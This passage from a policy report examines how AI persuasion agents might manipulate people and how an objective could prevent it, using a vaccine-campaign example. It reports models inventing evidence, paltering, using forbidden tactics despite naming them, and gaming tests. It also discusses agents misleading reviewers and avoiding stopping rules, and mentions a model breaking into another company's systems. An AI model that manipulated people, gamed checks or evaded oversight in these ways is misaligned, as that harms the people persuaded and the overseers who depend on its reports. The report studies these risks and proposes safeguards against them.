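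In OpenAI's examples, the model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Nor may it write a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The user in that last example doesn't ask for anything false, so the rule apparently also covers honest arguments aimed at a narrow audience. That makes it a poor definition of manipulation, but it is easier to defend as a way of keeping political arguments in public, where opponents can answer them.

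In another example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. He asked to be persuaded, so it is hard to see how he could complain of manipulation, but OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

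OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also bars customers from using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use them for translation, planning and other work that people direct. A campaign could therefore draft a single speech with them, but not run a system that writes to a million voters. Unlike Article 5, this rule addresses scale directly, but it does not cover campaigns about ordinary public policy.

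Refusals can have some effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The account comes from OpenAI, which also described signs of a large and sustained operation. An organisation that can run such an operation can presumably find another model or write the posts itself.

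Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says the company generally prefers cultivating good values in its Claude models to giving them strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, partly because one model talks to so many people.

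This standard is close to the tests of reasons and openness, and it would rule out the exaggerated story about the sick child. But it applies only to Claude's own attempts to influence the people it talks to. If the health agency asks Claude to draft a one-sided leaflet, Claude has to consider how much harm the leaflet might do. A sentence that Claude should not say to a parent could therefore be acceptable in the agency's leaflet. Relying on judgement allows for such differences, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict what Claude will do or to prove that it broke a rule.

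Google treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has included a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. If a model reaches the threshold, Google has reason to add safeguards. The threshold doesn't specify which messages a less capable model should refuse, and in the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, the model used manipulative cues even when researchers had not asked for them.

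### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which named persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track, with levels from "low" to "critical". At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks only three categories, and persuasion is not one of them.

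OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change "strikes me as a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, and that persuasion is difficult to test before release.

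The defence is partly right. A laboratory test can't measure how many people a campaign will reach, which matters as much as how persuasive each conversation is. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured the persuasiveness of 19 models, so developers can test at least that. Monitoring after release also misses conversations with models that people run on their own computers, because the developer can't read them. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, four months after dropping the category.

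The old threshold would not have helped much with small shifts in attitude either. A model that moves people ten points on a 100-point scale is far from able to convince almost anyone of anything, but it could decide a close referendum. Restoring the category would be worthwhile only if OpenAI also set a threshold for effects on a population.

European law has led OpenAI to address manipulation again, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written partly to meet the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and includes campaigns to manipulate public opinion. For the other three risks it lists, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets three tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and again prefers monitoring after release. Its examples of severe harm are more than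 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which don't fit a gradual change in public opinion.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had decided that an upcoming model might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The changes Axios describes concern security, monitoring and training, not persuasion.

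### Do models follow their developers' rules?

A published rule protects people only if the model follows it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They split each company's rules into separate statements and used GPT-4.1 to write questions to test each one. They kept 20 questions per statement, or 2,360 in total. A model then judged whether each answer followed the rule. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own answers, so a company could not blame a bad score on a rival's interpretation.

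Anthropic's model followed its company's rules in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. GPT-4.1 did worse than its own average on avoiding political manipulation, the rule most relevant to this report.

These figures come from models that are all now old. They don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. The judges could also be too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule about emergencies called for generic advice. The ranking of the companies is even weaker evidence, since each was judged against a different set of rules, and Google's dated from 2022.

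OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. In the company's own tests, newer models follow it more closely, but even rare failures add up when an agent talks to a million parents.

### The vaccine agent under each set of rules

The table assumes that the agency is in the EU for the European rules and is a federal agency for the American ones.

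| Rules | Permit | Forbid | Leave undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Accurate messages, and probably exaggeration that causes no serious harm | Deceiving young men about the heart complication, if serious harm is likely | Whether a changed survey answer can count as distorted behaviour |
| EU political advertising regulation | Official information about the vaccine | Unlabelled advertisements in a referendum on compulsory vaccination | When health information becomes political |
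| Digital Services Act | Promoting accurate vaccine posts under published criteria | Keeping the main ranking criteria secret | How far a large platform must go to correct false beliefs about vaccines |
| US federal law | An openly sponsored, one-sided campaign | Hiding the agency's role | How to treat messages that no official chose |
| OpenAI's rules | A leaflet for the general public | Manipulation on a large scale | Whether confidence in a vaccine is a political view |
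| Anthropic's constitution | Emotional appeals that fit the facts | Exploiting a parent's panic in conversation | Whether Claude should accept a fixed target of 75% |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Use of models below the threshold | No particular message | What counts as severe harm from a change in beliefs |

The question about political views could decide whom the agent may write to. Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to trust the COVID-19 vaccine, so an agent trying to reach 75% would have good reason to write to Republican parents. If their doubts are political views, OpenAI's rule might stop the agent from sending them even an accurate message designed for them, but the rule doesn't apply if the doubts are beliefs about health. The agency could avoid the problem by sending everyone the same message, but it might then fail to answer Republican parents' questions.

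None of these rules clearly forbids the agency from rewarding its agent for reaching 75%. They mostly cover the messages the agent sends, the people it targets and the harm it causes. An agency could therefore approve an objective that encourages manipulation without breaking any rule, and discover violations only after the agent had found messages that worked.

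## How could an AI agent's objective permit or exclude attitude change?

Existing rules let the health agency reward its agent for reaching 75%, so the agency has to set its own limits when it writes the objective. Suppose the agent can do one of three things next month: send parents honest information, exaggerate the dangers of the disease, or make appointments easier to book. The invented figures below show, in percentage points, how each action would affect uptake (the share of children who get vaccinated) and parents' scores on a quiz about the vaccine's benefits and risks.

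| Action | Change in uptake | Change in uptake if beliefs had stayed the same | Change in quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest information | +2 | 0 | +15 |
| Exaggeration | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Easier booking | +4 | +4 | 0 |

Information and exaggeration raise uptake only by changing what parents believe. Easier booking helps parents who already wanted the vaccine but never found a convenient time. Each of the three columns could serve as the agent's objective, and each would lead to a different campaign. If the agency rewards uptake, the agent exaggerates. If it rewards only the uptake that doesn't depend on changed beliefs, the agent improves booking. If it rewards quiz scores, the agent informs people.

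### Banning attitude targets

The simplest design forbids any objective that mentions an attitude. The agency would drop its 75% target and tell the agent only to raise the vaccination rate. This would help somewhat, because the agent could no longer get closer to its goal by rewording a survey, and it could succeed by sending a vaccination van to the factory gate.

But exaggeration still scores higher, by 5 points to 4, because changing the parent's belief is now a means to the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses such incentives with the same arrow diagrams that Carroll and colleagues use. In the agency's diagram, arrows still lead from the message to the parent's belief, then to the appointment and the reward, so the incentive to change beliefs remains despite the ban.

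*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if one of these chains passes through that outcome. If the diagram is right, an auditor who finds no such chain through parents' beliefs can therefore rule out intentional influence on those beliefs.

A stricter ban could prevent the agent from writing messages and let it only manage appointments. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system's incentive to manipulate people depends on its power to influence them as well as on its stated objective. An agent that can only arrange for clinics to open on Saturdays has little opportunity to frighten anyone. But it also can't answer a worried parent's question or correct a dangerous rumour, which a health agency ought to do.

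### Giving no credit for changed beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to change beliefs while still letting it send messages. They call part of the world a delicate state if specifying a reward for it is hard and deliberate influence can easily damage it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs the agent should promote, or may think it wrong to rank them.

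Their solution is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. Let B(a) be the beliefs parents hold after the agent takes action a, and let U(a, b) be the uptake when the agent takes action a and parents hold beliefs b. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest U(a, B(a)). A path-specific agent chooses the one with the highest U(a, B(d)), where d is a default action, such as doing nothing. The designers estimate what parents would have believed without the campaign, then calculate the reward as if parents held those beliefs.

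Suppose 60% of children would get vaccinated if the agent did nothing. Exaggeration raises actual uptake to 65%, but the path-specific calculation still gives 60%, because it assumes that the message frightened nobody. Easier booking raises uptake to 64% by either measure, so the agent chooses it.

The paper gives the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short path. Similarly, the vaccine agent could add appointments when good news made parents more confident, but it would have no incentive to create that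 confidence itself.

The designers also have to choose how to estimate the default beliefs. They can simulate what would happen under a default policy, apply a rule about how beliefs usually change, or freeze beliefs at their starting point. Freezing them is easy, but it works badly if regulators confirm the heart complication in the fourth month. The agency would then calculate rewards as if young men had never heard the news, which a good simulation would include.

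### What a path-specific objective misses

The main drawback for a health agency is that the agent gets no reward for honest information, just as it gets none for exaggeration. If a false rumour were keeping parents away, the agent would gain nothing by correcting it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes a similar criticism of objectives that judge outcomes by how people would have developed without the system. Such objectives leave no room for helping people do better than that.

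The objective removes the reward for changing beliefs but doesn't penalise the agent for changing them as a side effect, so exaggeration also scores no worse than zero. Suppose more parents click on a booking link when the message begins with a frightening sentence. If the designers classify clicking as part of access in their diagram, the agent will be rewarded for the extra bookings and keep the sentence. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which diagram is correct.

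Farquhar, Carey and Everitt simulated a recommender system that chose articles for users who grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but preferences changed somewhat even when the system chose articles at random. The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that influence not aimed at a particular result is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. This argument is weaker if a single AI system supplies most of what people hear.

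Experiments also usually can't measure the effects the agent is supposed to count, unless those effects take only one step. Suppose easier booking brings a mother to a clinic for her child's first dose. She then becomes more likely to return for the second, partly because the clinic now has her number and sends reminders, and partly because a nurse has reassured her. To count only the effect of the reminders, researchers would need to know what she would have done if she had visited the clinic but kept the beliefs of someone who had stayed at home. They can randomly assign parents to easier booking, but they can't observe the same mother both visiting the clinic and staying at home. A simulation can calculate the answer, but then the agent's reward depends on the simulation's assumptions about why mothers come back.

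Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge these limits. They add that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical question. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* described an earlier version of the idea, for an AI that might rewrite the program that calculates its reward. That case is much easier because engineers can inspect a program and nearly everyone agrees that the AI should not change it.

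### Penalising changes in preferences

An agency that wants to discourage side effects could subtract points from an AI agent's score when people's attitudes change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how an unreleased recommender system would change their preferences. They then compared the prediction with users' initial preferences and with the preferences users would develop under random recommendations, both of which they considered fairly safe reference points.

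The researchers rewarded the system equally for how much users valued each item at the time and how much they would have valued it at each reference point. In a simulation, a system that maximised only long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. It had achieved its engagement score by changing users' preferences to match what it recommended. The penalised system scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences. The sum of all three scores was 6.33 for the engagement-only system and 16.05 for the penalised one.

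Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the system to increase the sum. More encouragingly, the sum still reached 15.52 when they trained the system on predicted users instead of the simulation's "real" ones. But both sets of users were simulated, in a setting designed to reward changing their preferences. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of how people's choices reflect their preferences, and the researchers accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes.

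For a health agency, those harmless changes include parents learning something true. Penalising the AI agent for any movement away from parents' initial beliefs would discourage honest information as well as exaggeration. The agency could avoid this by applying Tarsney's standard and penalising the agent only for moving parents further from the views they would hold if well informed.

### Rewarding understanding

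It may be simpler to reward what parents know. Medical researchers have long tried to measure whether patients make an "informed choice". *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* describes an informed choice as one that reflects the best current evidence and the person's own values, and is made without deception or coercion. A mother can therefore make an informed choice to refuse a vaccine.

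*Effectiveness of a Web-Based Tailored Intervention With Virtual Assistants*, a trial of online support for mothers deciding about HPV vaccination, measured uptake and informed decisions separately. It counted a decision as informed if the mother knew enough about the vaccine and the decision matched her attitude to it. An AI agent could exploit the second condition by frightening her until her attitude matched the decision it was promoting. Knowledge tests are a safer objective because a frightening message doesn't help her answer factual questions unless it also informs her.

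In the vaccine example, exaggeration lowers quiz scores by 5 points because it leads parents to overestimate the danger of the disease. That result depends on which questions the quiz includes. If it covered only the vaccine's benefits, the agent could do well by hiding the risks. A better quiz would include questions such as how many young men in 100,000 develop the heart complication, with marks taken off for guessing too high or too low. The agency could add that question as soon as regulators confirmed the complication, and the agent would then gain by telling young men about it.

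*Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) discusses the problem of deciding what people ought to know, and criticises fixed thresholds and treating informed choice as a simple yes or no. A pass mark would be particularly unhelpful for an AI agent, because the agent could concentrate on parents just below the mark and ignore those who knew least. An average score would give it some reason to help everyone. The agency would also have to keep changing the questions, or the agent might teach parents the answers without helping them understand the subject.

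Asking parents whether they feel informed would be a poor substitute, because people in the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Better understanding doesn't always change behaviour. *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions* found that a more informative invitation increased knowledge but not people's intention to attend. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* likewise found that messages about the vaccines' risks and benefits had little effect on British participants' intentions. The two-point rise in uptake that the example attributes to honest information may therefore be optimistic.

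These results also suggest that honesty doesn't have to put people off. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, people who read a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines were as willing to get vaccinated as those who read a persuasive one. People who began with negative or neutral views trusted the balanced message more. But in a second experiment, about nuclear power, the persuasive message produced more support even though people trusted it less. An agency therefore can't promise that honesty will always work as well as persuasion.

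If the agency needs higher uptake, it can reward the agent for both access and understanding. Suppose the agent can now combine actions whose effects add up, and each quiz point is worth a tenth of a point of uptake gained through access. Easier booking with honest information then scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, while easier booking with exaggeration scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The weight of a tenth is a judgement about how much an informed public is worth, and the agency should be prepared to defend it.

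A quiz is much less useful for attitudes that facts can't settle, such as warmth towards a political party.

### Can an instruction to be accurate prevent manipulation?

An agency might keep a target for attitudes or uptake but restrict how the agent pursues it. For example, it could reward total uptake but forbid any action that lowered quiz scores. That would rule out exaggeration, and an agent that could combine actions would choose honest information and easier booking, for a gain of 6 points. Unlike a path-specific objective, this one rewards honest persuasion. It is less certain that a real agent would obey the restriction.

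Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested one of the simplest restrictions, an instruction to be accurate. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, also allowed to invent evidence, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

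In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. When it did try, it was about a third less effective than without the instruction.

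The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they did not preregister the experiment separately. But the drop is large, and it makes sense that having to be accurate would hinder someone defending a false theory more than someone attacking it. The researchers' automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

The fourth experiment suggests that an agency can't rely on a model's own safeguards. Given permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it.

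After these conversations, the researchers told people that the chatbot might have misled them, and another AI corrected its false claims. In the first two experiments, this reduced belief to below its starting level. An agency that discovers its agent has exaggerated should therefore contact everyone who received the messages, although a correction weeks later may not work as well.

### True claims that mislead

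Even in its most accurate conversations, the chatbot increased belief in theories that were mostly false. In the first three experiments, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting theories. Costello and colleagues explain this as "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot can choose facts that look suspicious, leave out their innocent explanation, or mention two events together so that they seem connected.

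The vaccine agent could do the same in the other direction. It could tell a young man that most side effects pass within two days and that millions of people have had the vaccine, without mentioning the heart complication. Both statements might be true, but they could leave him thinking there was nothing else to know.

An agency could require every message about safety to include certain facts, such as the main risks to the recipient. It should also test what people believe after reading it. If young men come away thinking they have no risk of heart problems, the message is misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate.

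### When the reward works against the instructions

Costello and colleagues gave their chatbots instructions but did not train them on the results. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did both in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Small Qwen models prosecuted cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence. The models' reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards a conviction. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

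The researchers then gave the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. This reduced the use of unacceptable tactics by 6% to 14% at first, but the benefit faded during training. The models identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning, yet used them anyway. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at recognising them but barely changed how they argued.

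Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic worked much better. Combined with the written definitions, it cut the use of these tactics by more than half. But the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, whereas the smaller model had become about three quarters more persuasive without the penalty. The penalty was also better at stopping coercion than distortion, so it would be less useful to an agency worried mainly about exaggeration.

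In this study, the same AI model played the juror and judged the tactics, so the figures may not apply to conversations with parents. The study also used a fixed list of evidence, which makes made-up evidence easier to detect than in ordinary conversation. Even so, an agency that trains its agent on attitude scores shouldn't expect written rules to be enough. It should either penalise violations in the reward or stop using the scores for training.

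### Approval, a short horizon and a stopping rule

An agency could go further and let the agent send only messages its staff have approved. Staff can check 20 messages properly, and the agent can then find out which works best. Staff should also approve who receives each message, since the agent might otherwise send the most alarming one to the most anxious parents. The agency should fix the wording of any disclosure too, so the agent can't weaken or drop it to persuade more people.

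Someone who approves messages one at a time may miss a plan that unfolds over several. For example, an agent could spend a month weakening parents' trust in their doctors so that its later messages meet less resistance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. The agent learns only from each step's immediate reward and a reviewer's judgement of how useful that step is likely to be later. The reviewer must not base that judgement on what actually happened next. The agent therefore gains nothing from a long-term plan unless the reviewer can see in advance why it is good.

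The researchers tested this on a model that first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but their method did not. They acknowledge that the method can't stop a single harmful action that is rewarded immediately, such as flattering a user. It also wouldn't stop a message that frightened a parent into booking on the spot.

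The reviewer can consider long-term harms that a short-sighted agent would ignore, such as lost trust in the next vaccine, but the agent then has an incentive to mislead the reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that asking the agent to explain its choices could make it easier for the agent to do this. A reviewer should therefore look at the rejected drafts and the evidence as well as the agent's argument for its preferred message.

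The agency also needs a stopping rule, such as suspending the campaign whenever regulators confirm a serious new risk. If the agent's reward depends on the total number of people it persuades in six months, every week of suspension lowers that reward. This gives the agent a reason to avoid anything that might trigger a suspension, such as asking parents about side effects. The agency should have people apply the rule, using reports that don't come from the agent. It should also reward the agent for its average weekly result while the campaign is running, so that suspending the campaign doesn't lower its reward.
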